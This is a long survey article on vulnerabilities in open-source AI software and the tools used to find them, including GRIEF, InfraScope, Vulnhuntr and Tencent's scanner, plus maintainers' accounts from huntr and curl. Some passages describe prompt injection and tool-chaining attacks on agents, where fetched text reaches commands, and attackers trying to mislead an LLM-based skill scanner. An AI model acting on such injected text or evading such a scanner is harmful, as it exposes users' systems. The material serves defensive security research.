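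An earlier study, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), gave a very different impression, classing 98 of 529 vulnerabilities (19%) as specific to language models. The gap probably comes mostly from definitions, since a vulnerability can be specific to language-model software without a model taking part in the attack. The choice of projects also matters. Of Ma's 2,888 vulnerabilities, 2,772 had nothing to do with language models, which suggests that huntr's list includes much general machine-learning software. Shifat's 18% for prompt injection comes from recent advisories about language-model packages, where such attacks should be most common.

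In 20 of the 41 cases, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or supplied its arguments. In the remaining seven, the software displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. Of the 41 cases, 51% were rated critical, a larger share than in the comparison groups, though the paper's abstract and main text are inconsistent about how much larger. The high share is unsurprising, since so many of the cases end with an attacker running code.

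These vulnerabilities are the best candidates for a type of their own, but they come from an old mistake, which is running text that the program had no reason to trust. The difference is that this text comes from a model. A finder who traces data from a user's input to a dangerous function may overlook the danger if the text that reaches the function is a model's answer, because the attacker never sent that exact text. Finders should therefore treat everything a model produces as if an attacker could have written it.

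### The same mistake in many projects

A more distinctive feature of AI software may be how often the same mistake appears in separate projects. Dong and colleagues collected their 251 vulnerabilities from 597 public records. For 232 of the vulnerabilities, the records included how an attacker could trigger them, so the researchers could group them by what the software was doing and what went wrong.

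Attackers could exhaust an inference server's resources in 16 cases across four projects, and bypass access controls in 13 cases, also across four projects. In 11 cases across seven projects, they could make the server send a request to an address they chose, which might be inside a private network. Nine cases across five projects involved unsafe deserialization while loading a model.

Copied code would explain some of this, but Dong and colleagues stress that different teams often build the same functions independently. Of the seven popular model-training frameworks they compared, six could resume from a saved checkpoint and six worked with vLLM. Two teams building the same feature can make the same mistake even if their code looks quite different.

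For example, LLaMA-Factory passed an adapter chosen by a user straight to `torch.load`, as described earlier. A similar tool, ms-swift, has a web page that also lets users choose an adapter, but it puts the adapter's location into a command that starts a separate program, which eventually calls `torch.load` without the necessary check. An analysis tool that follows function calls would lose track at the command, and a search for copied code would also miss the flaw. Flaws within a single project can resemble each other more closely. In LlamaIndex, the modules for two databases, Couchbase and DuckDB, each inserted a document's identifier directly into a command that deletes records, which exposed both to SQL injection.

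As the number of new projects grows rapidly, such mistakes can recur in more places. Dong and colleagues counted 73 new projects in February 2026 alone. Of these, 53 were agent frameworks, and 36 of those closely resembled OpenClaw, an existing agent project. A published advisory for one project therefore helps anyone looking for vulnerabilities in similar projects, whether to fix or exploit them. The researchers built InfraScope, a tool that uses advisories to search for such vulnerabilities automatically.

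All the vulnerabilities come from 18 of the 688 projects. The patterns recur in the projects that people have examined, but nobody knows how common they are in the rest.

### Severity and speed of repair

Several of these studies describe vulnerabilities in AI software as unusually severe. The share rated high or critical ranges from 35% to 72% in the table, compared with 50.3% for GitHub advisories in general, according to *Agents on the Patch Path*. Shifat's and Ayala's samples are above that baseline. Liu's is well below it, partly because one TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities.

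The difference looks larger in Ayala and Garcia's own comparison, which sets their 72% against 24.6% for all entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in 2022. But the NVD column has no separate "critical" level, which suggests that it uses an older version of the CVSS scale, so the two figures may not be comparable. Bounty hunters also have little reason to spend time on minor faults that pay badly. Recent language-model packages plausibly have more severe vulnerabilities than average, since many of them exist to run code or commands, but these figures do not show that AI software as a whole does.

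Ayala and Garcia also report that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the vulnerabilities in other software. They take this as a sign that AI vulnerabilities are harder to fix.

Other explanations are at least as likely. The non-AI reports date from September 2021 to September 2023 and the AI reports from then until February 2025, so maintainers had less time to address many of the AI reports. Huntr also changed owners in mid-2023 and began to focus on AI. A fix rate of 99.7% is so high that the platform may have published few unfixed reports in its earlier years. The paper's accompanying poster gives the unfixed share as 0.03%, but a 99.7% fix rate would leave 0.3%.

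Samples from other sources show higher fix rates. About 80% of the advisories collected by Shifat and colleagues had a fix, and Liu and colleagues found that only 3.1% of the vulnerabilities in the packages they studied had never been fixed. These figures may overstate how often vulnerabilities are fixed, since maintainers often publish an advisory only when a fix is ready.

Ayala and Garcia present their results as preliminary. Ayala announced a talk in Seoul in September 2025, and its abstract, *Highlighting the Uniqueness and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, repeats the claim that AI vulnerabilities are harder to fix. No full paper seems to have followed, so the comparison of fix rates still lacks the analysis needed to separate the effect of difficult repairs from the effect of changes in the platform.

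Liu and colleagues measured a different delay, from the release of the first vulnerable version to public disclosure. The median was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. They suggest the delay is longer because fewer people examine the packages that language models depend on. That explanation seems odd, since TensorFlow, one of the best-known AI projects, dominates the sample.

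Overly broad version ranges, like the one OSV seems to give for the Transformers vulnerability, could also lengthen the measured delay by making a mistake look older than it is. Liu and colleagues used the security company Snyk's database instead, but if its ranges are similarly broad, the median is too high.

The same study found that known vulnerabilities in a package often remain in the projects that depend on it. Of the 33 language-model repositories that listed the package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. These repositories aren't necessarily open to attack, because a project may never use the faulty part of a package. But only nine of the 52 repositories had ever accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability, so most had probably not checked whether they were affected.

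### What never reaches an advisory

Developers often discuss security problems in public without anyone writing an advisory. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there. Only about 1% contained words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". The researchers trained a small language model on examples they had labelled by hand, and it classed 14% of the discussions as related to security. Adding the posts they had confirmed themselves brought the total to 312,868 discussions, of which 320 were linked to a CVE number.

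Nguyen and colleagues count an accidental failure as a security issue if it makes a system unavailable or unreliable, so their figure of 300,000 is not a count of unreported vulnerabilities in AI software. In the 753 posts they read, the most common problem was incompatible software, such as a program that crashed because it did not recognise a type of file. Most maintainers would call that an ordinary bug. Even by the researchers' own definition, 13.3% of the posts they checked had nothing to do with security.

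Some of the other posts describe dangers that an advisory database would probably never record. One warned that users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet by copying a setting without understanding it. In such a case, the code may contain no mistake to assign a CVE number to, but an attacker could still take over the machines. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times, which supports its high ranking in Shifat's count. Problems with models and data made up only about 16% of the issues that Nguyen and colleagues identified. Their categories are much broader than Ma's, but both studies found that most of the problems are in ordinary software.

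Searching by keyword causes errors in advisory studies too. Of Shifat's 295 advisories, 35 concerned unrelated packages, such as Wasmtime, a general tool for running programs in isolation. The researchers removed these before labelling the 100 by hand, but the counts of weakness types still include them. They could not count the advisories their search had missed. For instance, an advisory about PyTorch that mentions only tensors and checkpoints could easily contain none of their search words.

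The choice of database also affects which vulnerabilities are found. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE numbers were missing from the NVD, which had fallen behind in processing new entries in 2024. When Ma and colleagues searched for the same components in three databases, they found 550 records in the NVD, 1,489 in GitHub's database and 1,751 in OSV. A study that used only the NVD, or a security team that relied on it for warnings, would have missed many vulnerabilities.

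None of these corrections can make up for the fact that some projects are searched more thoroughly than others. TensorFlow's many vulnerabilities in 2021 probably reflect a thorough examination more than a sudden decline in the quality of its code. Bounties also direct attention to particular projects. The bounty platform huntr supplied Ayala and Garcia's reports, Ma's list of components and some of Dong's records, so when these studies agree, it is partly because they draw on the work of the same finders. An agent framework may have no advisories because it is well written or because nobody has examined it.

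## Experiments with automated tools on AI software

In an experiment, researchers can run one tool on many projects, including those without advisories, and count both its correct and false reports. Several groups have tested tools on AI software since 2024. Some tools read source code, while others send requests to a running server.

### Vulnhuntr: following input through the code

In October 2024, Protect AI, the company behind the huntr bounty platform, released Vulnhuntr, a tool that uses a language model to find vulnerabilities. A user's input often passes through several files before it reaches a dangerous operation, and models at the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. Vulnhuntr therefore started by giving the model, usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5, one file that handled outside requests and prompting it to identify possible vulnerabilities. The model then requested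 other functions one at a time until it had the whole path from the user's input to the server's response. Finally, it wrote an explanation, a proof of concept and a confidence score out of ten.

The developers had first tried training models on examples of vulnerable and repaired code. Those models raised many false alarms and missed vulnerabilities that spanned several files.

Protect AI reported that Vulnhuntr found more than a dozen vulnerabilities within a few hours in AI projects with over 10,000 stars each. *Vulnhuntr*, the project page for a later version of the tool, lists ComfyUI, Langflow, FastChat and RAGFlow among the affected projects. The company did not say how many of the tool's reports were false. It warned that two runs on the same project could give different results, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a project is safe.

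Vulnhuntr left users to test its proofs of concept, which could be wrong even when the tool gave them a high confidence score. In a sample report on RAGFlow, it gave a score of eight to an attack that relies on RAGFlow executing a piece of text. But according to the tool's own description, RAGFlow only uses that text to look up an entry in a table, so the attack as written probably would not work. The project page still lists the vulnerability as real and fixed.

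### GRIEF: when valid requests interfere with each other

Some faults in inference servers occur only when several requests overlap, so a tool that follows one input through the code is likely to miss them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for such faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures.

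Many of the faults involve the KV cache. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with the keys of earlier tokens and draws on the values of those that match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. These are the intermediate results that LMCache shares between machines.

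A server can also share keys and values between users. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, the second can reuse those computed for the first. Memory is limited, so the server constantly discards old entries and gives their space to new requests. It has to keep track of which space holds which text as other requests arrive, finish or get cancelled.

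If the software loses track of which keys and values belong to which text, a request may read the wrong ones. The model then continues from a context that differs from what the user wrote, and may give a fluent but wrong answer. Nothing crashes, because the keys and values are still valid numbers. This can happen even when both users' requests are well formed.

### Mutating a timetable of requests

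Most fuzzers alter the bytes in a file or message. GRIEF alters a trace, which specifies when several clients send requests, how long their prompts are, and when they cancel or disconnect. It generates the prompts and labels each with a prompt family. Requests in the same family always contain identical text, so a difference in their answers between two traces cannot come from the wording.

GRIEF changes traces through three kinds of mutation:

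- Timing mutations move events earlier or later, so that two requests that previously ran one after the other might now overlap.
- Event mutations add, remove or change an action, for example by cancelling a request while the server is still working on it.
- Splicing joins parts of different traces, adjusting the times and identifiers so that the result still makes sense.

GRIEF can also direct the splicing by placing a part that fills the cache just before one that puts the server under heavy load, when the server is most likely to discard and reuse cache entries.

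Zhao and colleagues call GRIEF a greybox fuzzer because it uses some information from inside the server. It records delays, memory use and cache events, and keeps the traces that caused unusual behaviour for further mutation. In their evaluation, they do not compare this approach with generating random timetables, so it is unclear how much the guidance helps.

### Telling a fault from noise

After each trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, severe delays, corrupted output and memory the server failed to release. Anything suspicious counts only as a candidate, because a model can answer the same prompt differently for harmless reasons. Even if the server always picks the most likely token, it may do arithmetic in a different order when it handles several requests together. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks.

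GRIEF therefore replays the trace under controlled conditions and compares the new output with the original. If they match, it drops the candidate. Otherwise, it finds the first token that differs and checks how likely each version was during the replay:

Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so zero means certainty and more negative values mean less likely tokens. GRIEF treats the difference as noise if the original token was among the *N* most likely during the replay and Δ is below a tolerance, ε. Otherwise it confirms a fault.

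The table shows two cases with invented numbers, using natural logarithms, *N* = 5 and ε = 0.5. In both cases, the original token is among the five most likely.

| Invented example | Near-tie | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | "so" | "63" |
| Replay's token | "then" | "87" |
| Log-probability of replay's token | −0.92 (40%) | −0.02 (98%) |
| Log-probability of original token | −0.97 (38%) | −7.02 (0.09%) |
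| Δ | 0.05 | 7.00 |
| Result | Noise | Fault |

In the near-tie, rounding could easily have decided between the two words. In the other case, the replay's token was about 1,100 times as likely as the original. Rounding would not normally produce such a gap, so the server had probably given the model different input. The rule is cautious, so it will dismiss a real fault if the first visible effect is to change a close choice between two words.

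GRIEF can also inspect the server's record of its cache, for instance to check whether the server has reused entries made with one adapter for a request that uses another. This can reveal a fault before it causes a wrong answer. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeat runs.

### What GRIEF found in vLLM and SGLang

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a very small model so that requests finished quickly. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed 10 of them, and two received CVE numbers.

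The paper's table of failure classes lists only 13 findings, two short of the paper's total: seven cases of corrupted state, four of severe slowdown and two of crashes. The table's ten confirmations match the paper's count, so the two missing findings must be unconfirmed. Developers confirmed all seven corruption faults, even though these are the hardest for an operator to notice.

The researchers tested how one of them, CVE-2026-7141, could affect a user by giving a larger model school arithmetic problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. One problem was to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. When it ran alone, the model answered 87 in all ten trials. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten, and the server reported no error.

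An attacker has little control over the result. Three unrelated triggering texts produced the same corrupted output, so it depended on the victim's prompt and its place in the schedule. The paper describes this kind of error as a wrong value copied from another request, but 63 is the victim's own 48 plus 15. Another example in the paper exaggerates the damage. The model correctly calculated that some chickens needed 20 cups of feed, then kept rechecking until its output was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the output, 40, as the answer.

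The slowdown was more severe. Eight clients used a vLLM server while a ninth repeatedly sent the same valid but unusual request, one at a time. Before the ninth client began, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of the eight clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and it recovered once the interference stopped.

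Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, but their medians give a ratio of about 1,550. Both figures understate the problem because they exclude requests that got no response. The researchers traced the delay to the single loop in vLLM that sends work to the graphics processor. The unusual request increased the loop's workload, and the operating system kept pausing the loop, which delayed every user.

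In SGLang, GRIEF found a crash in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 traces. Under a particular mix of valid requests, the server's record of which adapters were in use stopped matching the adapters it had loaded, and the server shut down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs looked normal until the end. A maintainer with only those logs would have struggled to find the cause, but GRIEF had saved the timing of every request and could replay them.

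These are strong results for at most two days of computing, but they come from two engines that the researchers chose. Zhao and colleagues say that other engines, and servers spread over several machines, may need additional code before GRIEF can test them.

### InfraScope: from a known vulnerability to its variants

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to find variants of published vulnerabilities. The tool divides the work among three AI agents, which in the experiments ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run).

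For the known vulnerability, the semantic modelling agent describes where the attacker's input enters, how it travels, which dangerous operation it reaches and what check is missing. For LLaMA-Factory's CVE-2025-53002, it describes the route covered earlier, from an adapter chosen on a web page to an unrestricted call to `torch.load`. The description does not depend on LLaMA-Factory's function names.

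The same agent then maps the project to be searched. It assigns files to roles from a fixed list, such as web interface or checkpoint loading, and uses CodeQL, a code analysis program, to record which modules call which. InfraScope uses these maps to choose projects that resemble the original, as ms-swift resembles LLaMA-Factory.

The inspection agent decides where to look, starting with modules that do the same job as those affected in the original project. It then checks modules that call them or are called by them, and leaves the rest for last. It works in short sessions and keeps notes on the files it has finished and the ideas it has rejected, so it does not have to start again when it reaches the limit on how much text the model can process at once.

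In ms-swift, the route from the web page to `torch.load` runs through a command that starts another program. InfraScope could follow the route past that command because it searched for any kind of route from a user's choice to the loader.

The verification agent tries to show that the finding is wrong or harmless. It checks that the route exists in the code, that an attacker could control the input, and that no other protection blocks the attack. It classifies the vulnerability as exploitable, exploitable only under certain conditions, confined to a risky library that the project does not expose, or not exploitable. If an attack looks possible and the software can be set up safely, the agent writes a proof of concept and runs it in an isolated container. The ms-swift finding became a GitHub Security Advisory, though the paper masks most of its identifier.

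### Fewer false reports, but many misses

Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope with eight known vulnerabilities and 20 target projects. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter CodeQL's warnings. Claude Code apparently ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 too, so the experiment compares ways of organising the search and does not measure Anthropic's own models.

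| Tool | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that were true | Missed, out of 69 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 77% | 45 | 51.7 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 39% | 44 | 384.4 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 38% | 59 | 14.7 million |

InfraScope found almost as many vulnerabilities as Claude Code with less than a seventh of the tokens. Maintainers may care more about false reports, since they would have had to reject 39 from Claude Code and only 7 from InfraScope.

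The number of misses is less reliable. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 20 projects contain, so the researchers pooled the candidates from all three tools and judged each one by hand. A vulnerability that none of the tools found does not count as a miss for any of them. The total of 69 is also puzzling, because the true reports add up to only 59 even if no two tools found the same vulnerability. The other ten or more may be candidates that a tool flagged and then wrongly rejected, or they may come from longer runs.

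Many of InfraScope's misses occurred because the researchers allowed only three rounds of inspection per project. In GPT-SoVITS, a voice-cloning program, the agent never reached some of the relevant files. With a higher limit, it reported the vulnerabilities in those files after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. The model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also sometimes stopped early. It dates from 2025, and a current model might well miss fewer vulnerabilities.

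The false reports are harder to eliminate, because running an attack can show that code will execute, but someone still has to decide whether the project promised to prevent it. For example, InfraScope flagged a notebook tool in NVIDIA's IsaacSim because it ran code supplied by a user, which notebooks are designed to do. The proof of concept worked, but it gave the user no new power. Anyscale had made much the same argument about Ray.

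The choice of test cases probably helped InfraScope. The researchers selected known vulnerabilities with detailed public records and projects with similar counterparts, because a search for variants needs both. Twelve of the links they drew between a known vulnerability and a true finding led back to the known vulnerability in LLaMA-Factory. InfraScope would have much less information to use if a project had an unusual design or if nobody had yet published the mistake.

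A separate test on OpenClaw, which is designed differently from the other agent projects, shows this difficulty. The test started from a flaw in a list of approved commands, where the check could interpret a command differently from the program that ran it. InfraScope found two related flaws, then began searching irrelevant modules because its list of roles did not suit OpenClaw. After the researchers corrected the map by hand, it found a third.

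### Other tools, and what confirmation means

Trend Micro has also searched for variants in AI software. Its *Introducing ÆSIR* (January 2026) describes a system in which AI agents look for suspicious code and human researchers choose the targets and check the findings. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) classifies this work as variant analysis, the approach InfraScope takes. Ten of the 21 findings Trend Micro lists are cases of unsafe deserialization in Tencent projects.

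Trend Micro also used the system to examine fixes. After NVIDIA fixed two vulnerabilities in its robot software Isaac GR00T in August 2025, the researchers found ways around both fixes, and NVIDIA closed those in November. Trend Micro counts 21 CVEs in all, but two CVE numbers appear twice in its list, so only 19 are different. The company gives no rate of false alarms or missed vulnerabilities, so its list shows that the system can find real vulnerabilities but not how much human work each one took.

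*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports far more findings, 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications. Almost 83% of them require the agent to use several tools in sequence, for example when text that one tool fetches ends up in a command that another tool runs. The search used about one million tokens for every three findings.

*ChainFuzzer*'s total is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which Ma and colleagues found only 41 vulnerabilities that needed a language model. Part of the difference is that *ChainFuzzer* concentrates on agents. Finders may also have left many such vulnerabilities unpublished, or maintainers may not accept everything that the tool counts as a vulnerability.

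Maintainers can help establish whether a tool's findings are real, but many projects lack the time to check them. Developers had confirmed ten of GRIEF's 15 findings when its paper appeared, and maintainers had acknowledged 11 of InfraScope's more than 20. The remaining reports may be wrong, or nobody may have examined them yet. A tool tested on vLLM, which has a team for handling reports, will tend to have more confirmations than an equally accurate tool tested on neglected projects. Comparing tools by how many CVE numbers their findings receive has the same weakness, because someone must accept and process each report before it gets a number.

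### False alarms in Tencent's scanner

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several jobs performed by AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent. One is to identify AI software running on a network and compare its version with a list of known vulnerabilities, which had 1,443 rules in June 2026. The scanner has attracted attention for its false alarms, but the published false-alarm rates do not concern the discovery of new vulnerabilities.

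The developers say this matching produces almost no false positives. However, if the scanner recognises a program but cannot determine its version, it reports every vulnerability listed for that program. An operator who has installed all the fixes could therefore still receive warnings about vulnerabilities that are already fixed. This is reasonable for a first check, where missing a vulnerable server is worse than investigating a safe one.

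Tencent's scanner also uses a language model to judge whether an agent skill, a package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do, is malicious. In Tencent's own test, the share of clean skills it wrongly flagged depended on the model, ranging from 1.20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.67% with GPT 5.5.

The percentages fit a test of 166 clean and 390 malicious skills, in which case the lowest and highest rates would mean two and 31 false alarms. The total, 556 skills, is the size of a subset of the same benchmark that *Scan Before You Install* (2026) uses to compare five other scanners.

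The highest rate means that the scanner flagged almost one clean skill in five. Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, misreads it as meaning that almost one flag in five is wrong. Only about 7% of the flags were wrong, because most of the skills in the test were malicious.

Nearly all skills in a real collection are clean. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 16 in every 10,000. For every 10,000 skills scanned, the lowest false alarm rate would produce about 120 false alarms, and the highest would produce more than 1,800. The true number of malicious skills may be larger than the study confirmed, but false alarms would still far outnumber correct alarms.

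Yang, Ying and colleagues also tested the scanner independently, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. It caught 79.8% to 87.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 7.3% to 13.6% of the benign ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the one model used in both tests, the scanner caught 96% of malicious skills in Tencent's test but 80% in the independent one, and its false alarm rate rose from 3.0% to 7.3%.

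The two tests differ. AI-Infra-Guard gives a score without a final verdict, so the independent researchers had to choose the score at which a skill counted as blocked. Even so, the drop is a reason to be careful with results from a benchmark that a tool's own developers built. The scanner did especially badly with DeepSeek on one set of skills from public collections, missing most of the malicious ones.

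In 324 of the 412 misses across the three models in the independent test, the scanner had detected the harmful content but classified it as harmless or outside its task. InfraScope's review stage could make the same kind of error, since an agent that removes false reports can also remove true ones.

An attacker may try to cause such errors, because the scanner reads files that the attacker wrote. Its developers told Zorz that they separate those files from the scanner's instructions, and called this "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The scanner also has no built-in login, although it holds the keys to every AI model it tests. Tencent advises restricting outside access to the scanner, as Anyscale does for Ray.

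## Maintainers' accounts and surveys: what happens when reports arrive

The experiments with automated tools relied on maintainers to confirm the tools' findings. Maintainers also see the reports that turn out to be wrong, which advisory databases leave out. Until the summer of 2026, many reports about AI software reached them through huntr, the bounty platform that closed Pluto's report on Transformers as a duplicate.

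### Huntr's rules

Huntr started in 2020 as a bounty platform for open-source software. In August 2023 Protect AI bought it, restricted it to AI software and announced a first contest on the Transformers library, with a $50,000 reward. Huntr said it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if a vulnerability let an attacker read or change a model or its training data.

Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, the finder sent a private report through a form, with a proof of concept that worked on their own installation of the software. Huntr then asked the maintainer whether the vulnerability was real. If the maintainer didn't answer, huntr's staff decided within 45 days. A valid report earned the finder a bounty and, where appropriate, a CVE number. Huntr also paid whoever wrote the fix, usually the maintainer. Payments went out once a month. Reports were due for publication 90 days after submission,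 but a maintainer could ask for more time.

A maintainer could object to a CVE, and huntr promised to respect most objections but reserved the right to overrule them if a vulnerability put many users at significant risk. If a maintainer didn't respond, huntr's staff made the decision, and they usually marked a report "informative" if it had no clear real-world effect.

The guidelines also settled a dispute between finders and developers. A library that loaded pickle files on the user's own machine did not normally qualify for a bounty, but a server that let strangers upload them did. LLaMA-Factory would have qualified because its web page let a stranger choose the file, while PyTorch's own loader normally would not have.

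Huntr had a separate programme for vulnerabilities in model file formats. Its *New top bounty* offered up to $3,000 for most formats but $1,500 for pickle, presumably because the dangers of pickle were already well known. At launch, huntr could not promise finders a CVE number or a publication date, so some of their findings may never have been made public.

### Apache refuses huntr's reports, and huntr stops taking them

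Huntr offered bounties on some projects hosted by the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit with hundreds of open-source projects, although the foundation had never asked for its reports. The foundation's volunteers occasionally looked at the reports as a courtesy, but stopped in 2026. According to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", and huntr offered no good way to manage reports automatically. The foundation notified huntr and got no response. Finders can still send findings through Apache's official channel, which does not pay for them.

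Apache suggested two possible causes, the closure of other bounty programmes and the spread of language models. But most reports sent through its official channel also involved a language model, and those from huntr still seemed especially sloppy. This suggests that the cause is the bounty money, or finders who go to a bounty site without reading a project's instructions. Apache published no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

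Huntr had tried to prevent this. It acknowledged in its guidelines a duty not to overwhelm maintainers, and it penalised people who sent spam. Its filters still seem to have failed, since poor reports reached Apache and Pluto's valid report was turned away.

The security company Palo Alto Networks bought huntr in July 2025. Its programme for open-source software took its last new reports on 30 June 2026 and locked all of them a month later. Huntr said a major reason for closing the programme was the heavy burden of triage on maintainers. It kept its model file programme open when it announced the change. Huntr now runs contests in which people attack AI agents on systems it controls, so its own staff can judge the results.

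Huntr said it would keep any unprocessed reports private and pay no more bounties on them. This protects projects from sudden publication, but any real vulnerability among them will stay in the software unless the finder reports it again or someone else finds it. The closure also affects research, because several studies of AI vulnerabilities, including Ayala and Garcia's, drew on huntr. The number of published vulnerabilities in AI software could now fall simply because finders have lost a place that paid for them.

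### Invented reports at curl

The best-documented account of the reports maintainers receive comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, although curl is not AI software. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and works on it full time, publishes figures on its security reports. In *The pressure*, a post from May 2026, he puts the number of curl installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

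*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team, then seven people, handled reports. Someone replied to a report within an hour on average. Several members then checked the claim, which took anywhere from hours to days. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker. For the few real vulnerabilities, they worked with the finder to agree on a severity and a first version of the fix.

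The project also began paying bounties in April 2019. Over almost seven years, the bounties led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000, which a separate fund covered. The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in the early years to less than 5% in 2025.

Stenberg blamed much of the decline on "AI slop", reports that a language model had largely made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk given that October, examines one of them. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and the debugger output offered as proof was invented. A maintainer has to check each of these claims before dismissing the report, while the sender may have spent only a minute on it.

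However, obvious slop can explain only part of the fall. Stenberg (2025) estimated that by mid-2025 it made up about 20% of reports, and that about 5% of all reports were genuine. Without the slop, the genuine share would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, but that its role was harder to detect. He also thought that the easiest vulnerabilities might already have been found.

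The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a commercial platform, to GitHub. GitHub's form had no labels for marking invalid reports and no way to publish them, and it sent the full text of each report by email. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

### Better reports, and far more of them

After curl went back to HackerOne, Stenberg (2026) reported in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered. The number of reports had also doubled. The gaps in this table are calculated from the rates he gave at different times.

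| Period | Reports to curl | Average gap | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 84 hours | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | 42 to 56 hours | Below 5% for 2025 |
| April and May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Under 24 hours | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 2.4 hours | Not given |

By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. He inferred this from their length, wording and detail, since reporters rarely name their tools. A few people may write that way without AI, but he would have to be wrong about many reports for the overall pattern to change.

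Someone asked him online why the quality had risen so suddenly. Posting as bagder, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer leaves out the end of the bounty a month earlier, which had removed the reward for made-up reports. But ending payments should have reduced the number of reports, and the number doubled. Better tools therefore probably explain the increase in good reports, while ending the bounty may have helped to get rid of the bad ones.

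By 17 November, 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed in curl in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in total (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Most were minor. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The next one came in the release of 14 October 2026, which he had brought forward by two weeks because of the flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A researcher at Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner, the company's tool for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a machine that uploaded data to a malicious server, though Stenberg thought the necessary conditions were very hard to meet.

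Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones because the team can't dismiss them after a quick look. Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks with extra hours at night, and in May he was spending almost every day on security reports. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was worried about his colleagues.

In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. One person emailed Stenberg privately anyway, and he ignored the message. Paying customers could still get help, but none of the companies that use curl without a support contract bought one. He concluded that these companies weren't worried. When he wrote about the break, he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it.

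### Bugs that are not vulnerabilities

A report can correctly describe a bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. A crash that only the user can cause, by combining options that nobody would combine, is a bug but is no use to an attacker. In his talk, Stenberg called AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context."

The clearest figures come from a batch that curl asked for. After Anthropic found the serious vulnerability, the project joined the OSS Scanner programme, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg gave the team's verdicts two weeks later:

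| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The one completely wrong finding described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something worth fixing. Only 11% identified actual vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's email had called all the findings vulnerabilities.

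About 43% of curl's other reports in 2026 had been bugs but not vulnerabilities. Part of the difference is because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. They might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. For the same reason, the 15–16% from April and the 11% from November do not show that AI tools got worse.

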